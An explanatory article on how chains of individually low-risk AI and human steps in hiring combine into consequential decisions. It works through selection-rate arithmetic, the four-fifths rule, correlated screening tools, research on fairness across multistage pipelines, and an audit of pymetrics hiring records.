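# How consequential decisions result from chains of low-risk AI tasks

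## What does it mean for a decision to result from a chain of low-risk tasks?

A *decision chain* is a sequence of steps, some done by AI systems and the rest by people, that ends in a decision about a person. In hiring, the usual example, an employer may use one tool to read CVs, another to check credentials, a third to search the resulting database, and others to summarise applications and book interviews. Each task looks clerical on its own, and a reviewer can reasonably classify it as low-risk, but together the tasks can determine who gets the job.

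A hypothetical employer has five vacancies and receives 1,000 applications. A CV parser copies the contents of each CV into a standard form and sends back any form it cannot complete, which leaves 800 applications. A second tool checks degrees and licences, which leaves 700. A recruiter searches a database of these applications and finds 100, which an AI model summarises. The recruiter reads the summaries and invites 40 people to interview. A scheduling tool books 30 interviews, and a manager hires five people.

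| Step | Applicants in | Applicants out | Share that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | 1,000 | 800 | 80% |
| Credential check | 800 | 700 | 87.5% |
| Database search | 700 | 100 | 14.3% |
| Recruiter reads AI summaries | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Scheduling tool | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| Manager's interviews | 30 | 5 | 16.7% |

No person reads anything about any applicant until the fourth row. By then, 900 applicants have been eliminated, 90% of the 995 who will not get a job. The search eliminates 600 of them. The recruiter and the manager, whom the company would presumably name if asked who does its hiring, together turn down 85.

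The company may be screening applicants by some criteria it never chose. If the parser fails on CVs with two columns, column layout helps determine who gets hired, even though no one at the company argued that it predicts good work. Removing applicants is not wrong in itself. When 1,000 people apply for five jobs, 995 will be rejected under any method, and recruiters left applications unread long before they had AI. Some removals are also clearly right, such as when a hospital declines to interview a surgeon who has no licence.

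### The terms, applied to the example

The hiring decision is a *consequential decision*, one that seriously affects someone's work, income, benefits, health or rights. *Screening* means removing some candidates from further consideration, as the credential check does. *Ranking* means ordering candidates so that those near the top get attention first, or get all of it.

A ranking doesn't itself remove anyone, but it screens applicants out when people can't read the whole list, as is generally the case in hiring. Suppose the search orders the 700 applications by how well they match the recruiter's keywords and displays the first 100. The other 600 remain in the database, where no one will read them, although no one has rejected them. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), a study of AI systems that evaluate CVs, describes hiring pipelines as typically "multi-stage and capacity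 constrained". *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI interviews, describes a conventional pipeline in which the length of the shortlist depends on how many interview slots the next stage has.

A *preparatory step* arranges information or logistics without giving a score or recommendation. The parser, the summaries and the scheduling tool are all preparatory steps. This classification depends only on what a step produces, not on its effects. The parser still causes 200 people to lose their chance, and the scheduling tool causes another ten to lose theirs, perhaps because the only free slots fell during their working hours.

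The remaining terms come from statistics used to measure discrimination. A *selection rate* is the share of a group's members who pass a step or a whole chain. Suppose the 1,000 applicants are 600 men and 400 women, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women get past the parser. The men's selection rate at that step is 83.3% and the women's is 75%. A group's *impact ratio* is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group, so the women's impact ratio at the parser is 75 / 83.3, or 0.90.

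Under the *four-fifths rule*, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, which is a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. The parser's ratio is 0.90. If the men's figure stayed the same, the ratio would fall below 0.8 only if 266 or fewer of the 400 women got through. The EEOC (2024), the US agency that enforces the law against discrimination at work, states the rule in guidelines that date from 1978. Under these guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant.

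The second of these hedges matters a good deal at the end of the example. If the manager hires three men and two women, each group has a selection rate of 0.5% over the whole chain and the impact ratio is exactly 1. With four men and one woman, the ratio drops to 0.375. Five hires are too few to distinguish an unfair chain from chance. The early steps give far steadier figures because they handle hundreds of people, but they also look least like decisions.

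The rule's legal standing in the United States is now in doubt. The Justice Department announced in June 2026 that it considers the guidelines unconstitutional. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November that would rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts from January 2027. The proposal then went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, and no final rule had appeared by early December. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers to keep monitoring, because liability for disparate impact (the legal theory the rule serves) will outlast the guidelines.

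The arithmetic does not depend on them. New York City requires auditors of hiring tools to calculate selection rates and impact ratios, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, uses 0.8 as a benchmark but does not treat it as a legal finding. Neither EU nor Spanish law contains that number.

### Three ways a chain settles an outcome

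Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, gave decision chains a formal definition. At each stage *t*, a decision function *f* produces some result for candidate *x*, and a rule *g* converts that result into 1 (go on) or 0 (stop). For a chain of *T* stages the outcome is

P(x) = f_T(x) if g_t = 1 at every stage before the last, and FAIL otherwise.

The simplest way for a chain to settle an outcome is removal, as the second half of that line shows. One 0 anywhere produces FAIL, and no later stage receives the candidate. Bower and colleagues call a chain that works only by removal a filtering pipeline. They point out that a later stage cannot necessarily repair an earlier one. For example, if only one or two members of a minority get interviews in the first stage, no others can be hired in the second.

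The same limit applies to quality, however well the recruiter interviews. Suppose the results of the parser, the credential check and the search are unrelated to applicants' ability at the job. Each of the five best applicants then has a one in ten chance of reaching the recruiter, so the recruiter sees, on average, one of the five every two hiring rounds.

Removal also tends to leave little record. At the Barcelona agency, analysts query a commercial platform called TalentClue and get back the profiles that match. Galdón-Clavell found that the agency does not record the profiles left out, so it cannot tell whether some groups appear less often than they should.

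A chain can also settle an outcome by accumulating differences that are each too small to matter alone. For example, a parser might get the end date of one job wrong because an applicant's CV gives dates in an unusual format. The credential check then confirms her degree but leaves that job unverified, the search ranks her a little lower because her record now shows fewer years of experience, and the summary mentions a gap. None of these would have led to her rejection alone, and a reviewer who examined any one of them would find a trivial error. Galdón-Clavell describes the same pattern as candidates move from search results to human review to shortlist, where slight disadvantages at the start can become substantial by the end. Groups' selection rates multiply along a chain, and so do the gaps between them.

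Bower and colleagues describe a related category, the cumulative decisions pipeline, in which each stage can build on the results of earlier ones. In their parole example, a court system computes a risk score for a defendant, a judge passes sentence, and a parole board later sees both the score and the sentence. In mortgage lending, the stages form a loop, because a credit score affects whether someone gets a loan and past loan decisions affect the credit score.

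The remaining way is to shape the information the next step receives. The AI summaries in the example determine what the recruiter knows about each candidate, even though they don't remove or score anyone. If a summary opens with an eight-month gap in employment and leaves out the project that would have explained it, a recruiter who judges soundly from that summary may still reject the candidate.

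One AI tool can also affect the judgement of another. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* reports that AI evaluators favour text written by the same model, even when the facts about the candidate stay the same. The size of the bias depends on both the model that helped write the CV and the model that reads it, so someone who inspects either tool alone could easily miss it.

These mechanisms require different kinds of evidence. Counting applicants before and after each step is enough to detect removal. Accumulation can be detected only by following the same applicants from one step to the next. Shaping may not change any count, because everyone who enters the step also comes out of it, so detecting it requires changing the step and observing what happens afterwards. One of the two experiments in *Better Together* does this by randomising whether recruiters see a report on the candidate's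 AI interview when they draw up the shortlist, while keeping the hiring manager unaware of who was in which group.

### "Does this tool decide?"

A conscientious reviewer could ask whoever is responsible for each tool in the invented chain whether that tool makes the decision, and each could truthfully say no. The parser copies text into fields, and an applicant with an incomplete form can send a better one. The credential check compares facts with a requirement that the company set. The search returns what the recruiter asked for. The summaries leave the invitation to the recruiter, and the scheduling tool offers times that candidates may accept or decline.

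The question itself is at fault. People naturally hear it as "does this tool decide who gets hired?", and no tool in the chain can do that. But hiring and rejection are not symmetrical. In the formula above, a candidate needs a 1 at every stage to succeed and only a single 0 to fail. A step that is powerless to get anyone hired may have complete power to keep someone from being hired. A more useful question would be which applicants could still get the job before this step and cannot after it. At the search, the answer is 600 people. (Even this misses the summaries, which act through someone else's choice.)

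*AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, 2025) presents an assistant with separate components that process documents, build candidate profiles, verify public data and score candidates, including penalties for risk. The system ranks the candidates but keeps a human as "the final authority", so its builder, too, can accurately say that the system does not make the decision. The paper reports 1.70 hours of work per qualified candidate, against 3.33 hours for an experienced recruiter. Presumably some of that time is saved because the recruiter no longer reads some of the material, which is a good reason to buy the system and also the reason its ranking matters.

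Laws can also apply to individual tools. New York City's law covers tools whose output serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions, according to the law firm Jones Day's summary, *New York City Releases Final Rules on Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). That test is broader than asking whether a tool makes the decision, but it still has to be applied to one tool at a time. In the older US guidelines, by contrast, the EEOC defines a selection procedure as any measure, "combination of measures, or procedure" that serves as a basis for an employment decision, including application forms that no one scores. The parser's form would probably meet that definition.

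### Splitting on purpose and splitting by purchase

A company could arrive at the invented chain by deliberately splitting a system to avoid rules. It might have started with one system that read applications and recommended 40 people, learned that this would attract regulation, and broken the system into pieces that each looked harmless. The chain could also form incidentally, because of the way companies buy software. The company might have bought a parser in one year and a scheduling tool in another, subscribed to a database that came with its own search, and switched on summaries when the vendor added them.

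There is good evidence for the incidental kind. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) describes modern hiring systems as assembled from different vendors' parsers, ranking algorithms and scoring models, in a market of more than 250 commercial tools. The employer then adds its own thresholds. Each party may sincerely believe it complies with the law while the assembled system produces biased results, and responsibility is divided among companies that see only their own part.

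The evidence for deliberate splitting is much weaker. The closest point in Sharma and Molamohammadi's analysis concerns audits. Rules that require an audit of an "automated employment decision tool" do not make clear whether this means the separate components or the integrated system, so employers can define the scope narrowly. This gives employers an opportunity, and perhaps a temptation, to limit what is audited, but it does not show that any of them split a system deliberately. A company could build its chain with no thought of avoiding rules and later choose to show an auditor only the ranking algorithm. Proof of deliberate splitting would need to be something like an internal memo recommending that the company break up a product so that its parts fall outside a rule.

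The company's motive makes no difference to an applicant whose CV the parser could not read, but it matters a great deal when choosing a remedy. A rule against evasion requires proof that the company meant to evade, so it would not cover a chain that formed only because the company bought its tools one at a time. If most chains arise this way, which seems likely though no one appears to have counted, a regulator who looks only for bad faith will miss most of them.

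## How can steps that each pass a fairness test fail together?

Small gaps between groups multiply along a decision chain, so a chain can fail a test that every one of its steps passes. The proof is short. At each step, divide the number of women who pass by the number who reached it, then multiply the results together. The women who pass one step are the women who reach the next, so each of these numbers appears once above the line and once below it, and cancels out. What remains is the number of women who get through the last step, divided by the number who applied. So if s₁, s₂, …, sₙ are a group's selection rates at the n steps, taken each time among the people who reached that step, its selection rate over the whole chain is

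S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Dividing the women's S by the men's shows that the ratio of two groups' selection rates over the whole chain equals the product of the ratios at its steps. This product rule holds regardless of why people pass and whether or not the steps are related.

Three steps with impact ratios of 0.9 each pass the four-fifths rule, but their combined ratio is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which is below the required 0.8. If every step only just passes, at 0.8, a chain of n steps has a ratio of 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.64 for two steps, 0.51 for three and 0.26 for six. For a six-step chain with equal ratios to stay at 0.8, each step would need a ratio of about 0.963.

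Splitting a tool can therefore also turn a fail into a pass. A single tool with a ratio of 0.64 fails. If a company replaces it with two tools that each have a ratio of 0.8 and together remove the same people, both tools pass, even though no applicant's outcome has changed.

The table continues the count of men and women in the invented chain past the parser, and its figures match the totals at every step.

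| Step | Men who pass | Women who pass | Women's rate ÷ men's, this step | Women's rate ÷ men's, since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | 500 of 600 | 300 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Credential check | 455 of 500 | 245 of 300 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Database search | 67 of 455 | 33 of 245 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Recruiter reads AI summaries | 28 of 67 | 12 of 33 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Scheduling tool | 21 of 28 | 9 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
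| Manager's interviews | 3 of 21 | 2 of 9 | 1.56 | 1.00 |

The chain's selection ratio falls below 0.8 at the search, but a careful auditor might have noticed a problem earlier. With this many applicants, the gaps at the parser and the credential check are too large to be plausibly due to chance (3.2 and 3.9 standard errors), so they could count as adverse impact under the US guidelines even though they pass the four-fifths rule. With 100 applicants and the same percentages, neither gap would be statistically significant.

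In the manager's row, the step that restores parity fails the fairness test. Three men and two women get jobs, which brings the chain's ratio back to exactly 1. But at that step alone the men's selection rate is 14.3% and the women's is 22.2%, so the men's impact ratio is 0.64, which fails the four-fifths rule. Five hires are too few to prove anything, but with larger numbers and the same percentages, the manager's step would be the only one to fail.

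(Because an impact ratio can't exceed 1, multiplying impact ratios works only if the same group leads at every step. Otherwise one has to follow the same two groups throughout and let the ratio go above 1, as the table does.)

### Tools that pass when tested alone

Applying the product rule requires the selection rate at each step among the people who reached it. A vendor that tests its tool before selling it has no data on those people, so it will probably test on a full set of applications instead. Even perfect results from that test may show almost nothing about the chain.

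To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the credential check and the search, each tested on all applicants, pass exactly half of group A and half of group B. Each tool has an impact ratio of 1. In group A, however, the two tools pass the same people, while in group B passing one has no bearing on passing the other. Out of 100 applicants in each group, the results are:

| | Pass both tools | Pass only the credential check | Pass only the search | Pass neither |
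|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Group B | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The chain passes 50% of group A and 25% of group B, an impact ratio of 0.5. Adding another tool with the same pattern would lower group B's pass rate to 12.5% and leave group A's at 50%.

This could happen even if no tool is badly made. Perhaps group A trained locally, and a CV from this group passes both tools if it names a well-known qualification and fails both if it doesn't. Group B trained abroad, so the credential check doesn't recognise the names of some degrees and the search misses some unfamiliar job titles, and these errors affect different people.

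If the tools' selection rates in a group are p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between passing one and passing the other, the share of the group that passes both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

When both rates are one half, this becomes 0.25 + 0.25ρ. Depending on ρ, the chain could pass anywhere from none of the group to half of it, and testing either tool alone gives no information about ρ.

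Whether an auditor notices depends on whom the auditor counts.

| What the auditor tests | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential check, on all applicants | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Search, on all applicants | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| Search, on those who passed the credential check | 100% | 50% | 0.5 |
| The whole chain | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |

So auditors who examine individual steps can find the problem if they follow the actual order of the chain. They will then blame the search, but they would have blamed the credential check if the company had run the search first. Neither vendor has a fault it could find and fix on its own.

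Testing steps separately can also make a chain look less fair than it is. Suppose the credential check passes 80% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.5, which clearly fails the test. The search passes 50% of A and 40% of B, a ratio of 0.8. If the tools' results are independent in group A but both tools pass the same people in group B, the chain passes 40% of each group. An auditor also can't safely multiply the ratios from separate tests. If three tools each have a ratio of 0.9 and all reject the same people, the chain's ratio is still 0.9, because the first tool has already removed everyone the others would reject.

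Dwork and Ilvento (2018) conclude in *Fairness Under Composition* that, in general, testing components separately cannot show whether the whole system is fair or unfair. They also describe how a gap between groups can appear even when each individual's results from different tools are uncorrelated. In their example, everyone in the first group has a 75% chance of passing a classifier. In the second group, half are certain to pass and half have a 50% chance, so the average is also 75%. Everyone gets two attempts and needs to pass only once, much as a student needs admission to only one college. The success rate is then 93.75% in the first group and 87.5% in the second.

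A hiring chain requires people to pass every step, which reverses the gap and favors the mixed group. After two steps, 56.25% of the uniform group and 62.5% of the mixed group remain. After three, 42.2% and 56.25% remain, an impact ratio of 0.75. A chain also moves individuals' chances further apart, with two steps turning chances of 100%, 75% and 50% into 100%, 56% and 25%. Dwork and Ilvento regard the gap in their own example as partly a technicality because a second attempt brings every individual's chances closer together, so their reasoning does not apply to a hiring chain.

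Correlation between software and people matters too. Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) find in *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* that a gender-balanced shortlist leads to less diverse hires when the algorithm's criteria correlate more closely with the manager's.

### Qualified for what?

So far the arithmetic has ignored merit. If more of one group's applicants lack a required licence, a fair credential check will produce unequal selection rates. Researchers therefore often use another standard, *equal opportunity*, under which qualified members of each group must have the same chance of selection. Bower and colleagues work with a version that allows a deliberate boost for a minority. A decision satisfies (1+ε)-equal opportunity if

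(1+ε) × P(selected | qualified, majority) ≤ P(selected | qualified, minority)

When ε is zero, qualified minority candidates do at least as well as qualified majority candidates. Bower and colleagues prove that if an interview stage has factor (1+ε) and the hiring stage after it has factor (1+δ), the whole pipeline has factor (1+ε)(1+δ). This is the same product rule, applied only to qualified people.

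The proof needs three conditions. The first, that nobody gets a job without an interview, is harmless. The second is that the hiring stage meets its standard among qualified people who got an interview, which a sensible auditor would test anyway. The third is that the interview stage meets its standard among people qualified for *the job*. Bower and colleagues admit that this condition is troublesome. Whoever runs an early step tends to judge it by that step's own purpose.

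Their example is a good worker who has a poor CV because they never had any guidance on writing one. In a hypothetical case, two groups each have 100 people who could do the job well, but 80 in group A and 50 in group B have good CVs. The company interviews everyone with a good CV, whatever their group, and then hires every interviewee who can do the job. Each step fully meets its own standard, but 80% of the capable people in group A get jobs and only 50% of those in group B do, so group B's hiring rate is 0.625 times group A's.

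The parser in the invented chain could have this problem. Its vendor could show that it reads well-formatted CVs equally accurately for men and women, but that result would be irrelevant if capable women were more likely than capable men to use a layout that the parser can't read. An organisation that controls every step could hold them all to the standard of the job, but this will be harder for a company that buys its steps from four vendors.

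### Fair at every step, or fair at the end

If two groups pass every step at exactly the same rate, counted among those who reached it, the whole process also passes the test, because the ratio of their pass rates is 1 at each step and so is the product of those ratios. Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues (2019) formalize this in *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection*, calling a process *locally fair* if it is fair at each stage and *globally fair* if its final selection is fair. Local fairness could mean equal rates among the people who reached each stage, or equal cumulative rates from the original pool. They prove that these two definitions are equivalent and that either implies global fairness, both for plain selection rates and for equal opportunity.

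This doesn't contradict the example of the correlated tools, because there the search passed 100% of group A's survivors and 50% of group B's. Its pass rates were equal on the full pool, but local fairness requires equal rates among the people who reach each step. The theorem also doesn't help a company whose steps have only nearly equal pass rates. If the rates are exactly equal at every step, they are equal for the whole chain. But if one group passes each of two steps at 0.8 times the other group's rate, it passes both at only 0.64 times that rate, which is below a 0.8 threshold.

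Requiring fairness at every stage, rather than only at the end, can lower a selection process's precision, the share of selected candidates who turn out to be good. Emelianov and colleagues define the *price of local fairness* as the best precision achievable when only the end must be fair, divided by the best achievable when every stage must be. They prove that this ratio can't exceed the smaller of 1/α and 1/P, where α is the share of candidates finally selected and P is the share who are good. The 1/P limit holds because picking people at random is fair at every stage and already has precision P, while no method can have a precision above 1.

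They then took three standard datasets, on incomes, criminal reoffending and credit, and artificially split each into two stages. The globally fair method had up to 60% higher precision than the locally fair one. But some globally fair methods selected the groups at very different rates in the first stage, with a gap of up to 0.6.

The results depended heavily on when the method could use group membership. When it had this information from the start, local fairness usually required little sacrifice, but methods that aimed only for a fair final result treated the groups more unequally at earlier stages. Hiding group membership at the first stage made those methods treat the groups more equally throughout. Emelianov and colleagues conclude that designers who want fairness at each stage can either hide group membership early or require the first stage to be fair.

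None of the three datasets is about hiring. The model also assumes that the decision maker knows how all the candidates' features are distributed, and that the numbers selected always equal their expected values. The second assumption becomes exact only as the number of candidates grows without limit, so it is a reasonable approximation for 1,000 CVs but a poor one for five jobs.

If a process is fair overall but unfair partway through, a later step must compensate for an earlier one. By the product rule, a step where men pass at rate m can multiply the chain's ratio by at most 1/m, because women cannot pass at a rate above 100%. The scheduling tool passes 75% of the men, so it could raise the ratio by a factor of at most 1.33, from 0.64 to 0.86. The manager, who hires one man in seven, could in principle raise it sevenfold. The most selective steps can compensate the most, provided enough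 people from the disadvantaged group remain.

Bower and colleagues give an example with 100 applicants, ten of them from a minority, for 20 interviews and two jobs. If the interview stage triples the relative chances of minority applicants and the hiring stage divides them by three, the minority can expect 0.2 of the two hires, or 10%, which matches its share of the applicants. Reversing the order gives the same expected number of hires, but the minority then gets only 0.71 of the 20 interviews on average, so in many hiring rounds no minority candidate will reach the stage that favours them.

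Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues (2024), in *From Models to Systems*, describe a similar problem in job recommendation systems like the one at LinkedIn, where several of them work. An early retrieval model cuts millions of items to a few hundred or a few thousand, and it can limit the whole system's fairness even if every later model is fair. They study fairness to the users who receive recommendations, not to job candidates, but the retrieval model has the same function as the database search.

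Such a repair also corrects only the ratio. When the manager in the invented chain hires two women, that does not help the 100 other women whose CVs the parser could not read, some of whom may have been better candidates.

### Correcting a chain without replacing its tools

A company that discovers a gap between groups may be unable to rebuild its tests. *Multi Stage Screening* (Blum, Stangl and Vakilian, 2022) examines what the company can do if the tests and their order are fixed and it can change only who moves on after each result. It can hold back some people who passed, let through some who failed, and use different rules for different groups. The aim is to give qualified members of every group the same chance of reaching a final interview, which is expensive but accurate.

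Their simplest example has one test. All qualified applicants in group A pass it, as do 80% of qualified applicants in group B and half of the unqualified applicants in each group. Under one correction, everyone in B who passed gets an interview, along with a random 80% of those in A who passed. Under another, everyone in A who passed gets an interview, along with everyone in B, whether or not they passed. Both corrections give equal opportunity. If half of each group is qualified, 64% of interviewees are qualified under the first correction and 57% under the second, although every qualified applicant gets an interview under the second.

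Blum and colleagues prove that the first approach generalises. For each group, multiply the selection rates of its qualified members across all the tests and find the group with the lowest product. At the first stage, hold back a random share of those who pass in the other groups, just large enough to bring their products down to the lowest, and then follow the tests as they stand. They call this the Opportunity Ratio policy, and no other equal-opportunity policy has higher precision. They also show that equality at every stage, rather than only at the end, costs no precision. (Emelianov and colleagues do find a cost, but they fix the number of people selected at the end, and Blum and colleagues let it vary.)

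Equalising each stage may make the company miss good candidates, however. In one of their two-stage examples, the first test works well for group A, passing three quarters of the qualified and none of the unqualified, but badly for group B, passing half of the qualified and a quarter of the unqualified. The second test has the same rates with the groups reversed. The company can apply each test only to the group for which it works well and pass everyone in the other group. Then 75% of qualified people in each group reach the interview, and no unqualified people do. At each stage, one group's qualified members pass at three quarters of the other's rate, so both stages fail the four-fifths standard even though the chain as a whole treats the groups equally. If the company also had to equalise each stage, and still keep out everyone unqualified, at most 56% of qualified people could reach the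 interview.

These corrections depend on treating people differently because of their group. Hsu and colleagues report that companies commonly use a single set of weights for everyone because group-specific weights raise concerns about disparate treatment, the US legal term for treating people differently by group. Blum and colleagues find that the best policy that ignores group membership can be much worse, and in some cases has to bypass every test.

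The policy also assumes that the company knows how often qualified people in each group fail each test, but a company generally never learns whether the people it rejected were qualified. It further assumes that a person's chance of passing a test depends only on group and qualification, not on earlier results, which isn't true of the correlated tools. If everyone in that example were qualified, the policy would calculate an overall pass rate of one half times one half, or 25%, for both groups and leave the actual rates of 50% and 25% unchanged.

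### When the result depends on who else got through

All these results assume that an applicant's chances at a step depend only on that applicant. But many later steps compare applicants with one another, so an applicant's chances also depend on who else reached that step.

Suppose the manager interviews six people on each of five days and hires the best one each day. Four women and four men are equally good, and better than everyone else. If the scheduling tool happens to put all four women on Monday and one man on each remaining day, all four men get jobs but only one woman does. Yet all eight get an interview, and the manager hires the best candidate every day.

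*Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) studies this kind of process using *individual fairness*, which requires similar people to have similar chances. D(u, v) measures how different two people, u and v, are for the purposes of the task, from 0 to 1, and their chances may differ by at most D(u, v). In the paper's two-stage model, a company picks a group of people, called a cohort, and then scores its members. The selection must be individually fair, and so must the scoring within any one cohort.

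These two conditions guarantee almost nothing about the result. For example, a company could divide all the candidates into teams and choose one team at random, so that everyone has the same chance. It could then give every member of the chosen team a score of 1 if it is one particular team, and 0 if it is any other. Teammates always receive the same score, but two identical people in different teams can receive 1 and 0 when the company picks them. This is the largest gap the scale allows, and because the difference between the two people is zero, no multiple of that difference can bound it. Dwork and colleagues contrast this with ordinary repeated classification, in which unfairness grows gradually from step to step.

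An auditor who checks each stage separately will miss the problem because both stages pass. Comparing the average quality of the cohorts doesn't solve it either, because a company could place each minority member in a cohort with a slightly stronger majority member, keep the averages level, and almost never promote anyone from the minority.

A company can do the same harm with good intentions. Dwork and colleagues describe one that puts its talented minority hires on the same team so they can support each other. In their example, Alice and Eve, who both have a qualification score of 0.8, share a team and receive 35 each from a bonus pool of 100. Frank also scores 0.8, but he has weaker teammates and receives 57. George, who scores 0.6 and is on Frank's team, gets more than Bob, who scores 0.7 and is on Alice's. If the company instead pays all members of a team equally, based on the team's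 average score, Alice gets 60 and Frank 40. Spreading talented people out therefore helps them under the first pay rule and hurts them under the second, so nobody can judge whether a way of forming teams is fair without knowing how the next stage will use the teams.

The solution Dwork and colleagues propose is to design the early stage so that it stays fair under every scoring rule that might follow, within some agreed family. They call such a selection *robust*. They prove that it is enough for similar people to have similar chances of landing in similar company, where two cohorts count as similar if no permitted scoring rule would treat the person very differently in one than in the other. How hard this is depends on the family:

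- If later scores ignore the cohort altogether, any individually fair selection is robust. A manager who marks each candidate against a fixed standard, and hires everyone above it, meets this condition. One who picks the best of the day does not.
- If replacing one member of a cohort with a similar person makes little difference to the score, the company can go through the candidates in random order, apply a fair classifier to each, and stop when the cohort is full. For a stricter guarantee that covers scores among only the people selected, they give another method: select each person independently with a fair probability, start again if too few get in, and otherwise draw the cohort at random from those who did.
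- If scores depend only on how many people of each quality level a cohort contains, the company can first set those numbers, roughly in proportion to the candidates available, and then choose fairly within each level.

Sometimes no fair first stage can make the final outcome fair. In one example, the first stage selects two of three identical people. A later rule gives both members of one possible pair 0, both members of another 0.5 and both members of the last 1. A fair selection has to choose each pair equally often, so the three people's average scores are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, counting 0 whenever a person isn't selected.

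One could instead test the whole pipeline at once. Dwork and colleagues accept that this would expose unfairness of this kind, but they consider it an impractical way to design a pipeline. It gives the designer of any one step no guidance, and it requires every step to stay fixed, when employers often need to change a later one such as pay. The manager who sets the pay may not even know that software screened the CVs.

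## What do records from real hiring systems show?

Applying the product rule requires a count of each group at every step of a chain, and hardly any published data follow real applicants that far. The largest set of records covers only one step, at 156 employers. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed these records in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They include 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people made to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022, all screened by one vendor, pymetrics. Bommasani and colleagues say theirs is the first study to observe one vendor's deployed hiring algorithms across many employers. The other evidence on shared algorithms, and on language models as screeners, comes from theory, simulations and controlled tests.

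Employers that used pymetrics sent applicants to a website to play 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and trust. For each client's job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 people already doing that job from random profiles in its database. The model then scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 meant "do not recommend". On average, the models recommended 58.2% of the applicants to a position.

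### Why the pooled figures pass

Researchers at pymetrics had earlier pooled all applications and found no gap in selection rates large enough to attract scrutiny under US rules. Bommasani and colleagues get the same result when they do so. The models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90.

They then tested each position separately, following the job-by-job approach in the US guidelines. They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will turn up some large gaps by chance, so they also applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%.

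| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions with enough data to test | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not of all 1,746. Without the correction for chance, it would be 17.6%. The positions in that 10.6% received a quarter of Black applicants' applications, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward, or about 29 for every 100 they sent.

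Pooling results across positions hides disparities at individual positions because it averages the gaps. Suppose a vendor recommends 60% of both White and Black applicants for nine positions, but 60% of White and 30% of Black applicants for a tenth, and every position gets the same number of applications from each group. The tenth position has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled rates are 60% and 57%, a ratio of 0.95. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, where the pooled rates for men and women could be equal.

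Even grouping the positions by occupation hid most of the problem. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group whose ratios fell below 0.8, to 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures are based on ten or fewer positions. An auditor who follows New York City's official guidance could also miss the problem, because the city's worked example appears to merge a vendor's data from several employers before calculating any ratio.

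The gaps for gender were much smaller, with adverse impact against women at 1.75% of positions. Adverse impact looks worse when race and gender are combined, with 44% of applications from Black women going to positions that had adverse impact against Black women. Part of that increase may come from the method, because the highest rate among many small groups tends to be higher than the highest among a few large ones.

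These results are surprising because pymetrics had tried to prevent them. Its games involve no names, addresses or schools, and the company aimed to remove bias from every model before using it. In a study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. One possible explanation is that the people who apply for a particular job differ from those on whom the vendor checked its model. The study that reported the results doesn't test this explanation, but if it is correct, this is a real case of a tool that passes when tested alone and still produces such results in use.

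### What the records leave out

Bommasani and colleagues assume that "do not recommend" meant rejection. This is reasonable, since the average position had 2,404 applications and nobody could read them all. But some employers saw three colours or five tiers instead of a yes or no, and the researchers do not know how hiring managers used any of these outputs. They cite other work in which recruiters with fewer applications shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18% to 31% of the time.

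About 60% of applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect their totals to be too low as a result, because they can't count these applicants and had to leave out positions where too few people reported their race. They are probably right about the totals, but the percentages are less certain because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

The records also end with the games. A position with an impact ratio of 0.75 at this step could have ended up at 1 or 0.5 after the interviews. The records also don't include how well the people hired did the job. Adverse impact can justify an investigation under US law, but without data on job performance, nobody can tell whether a fairer model would have served the employer equally well.

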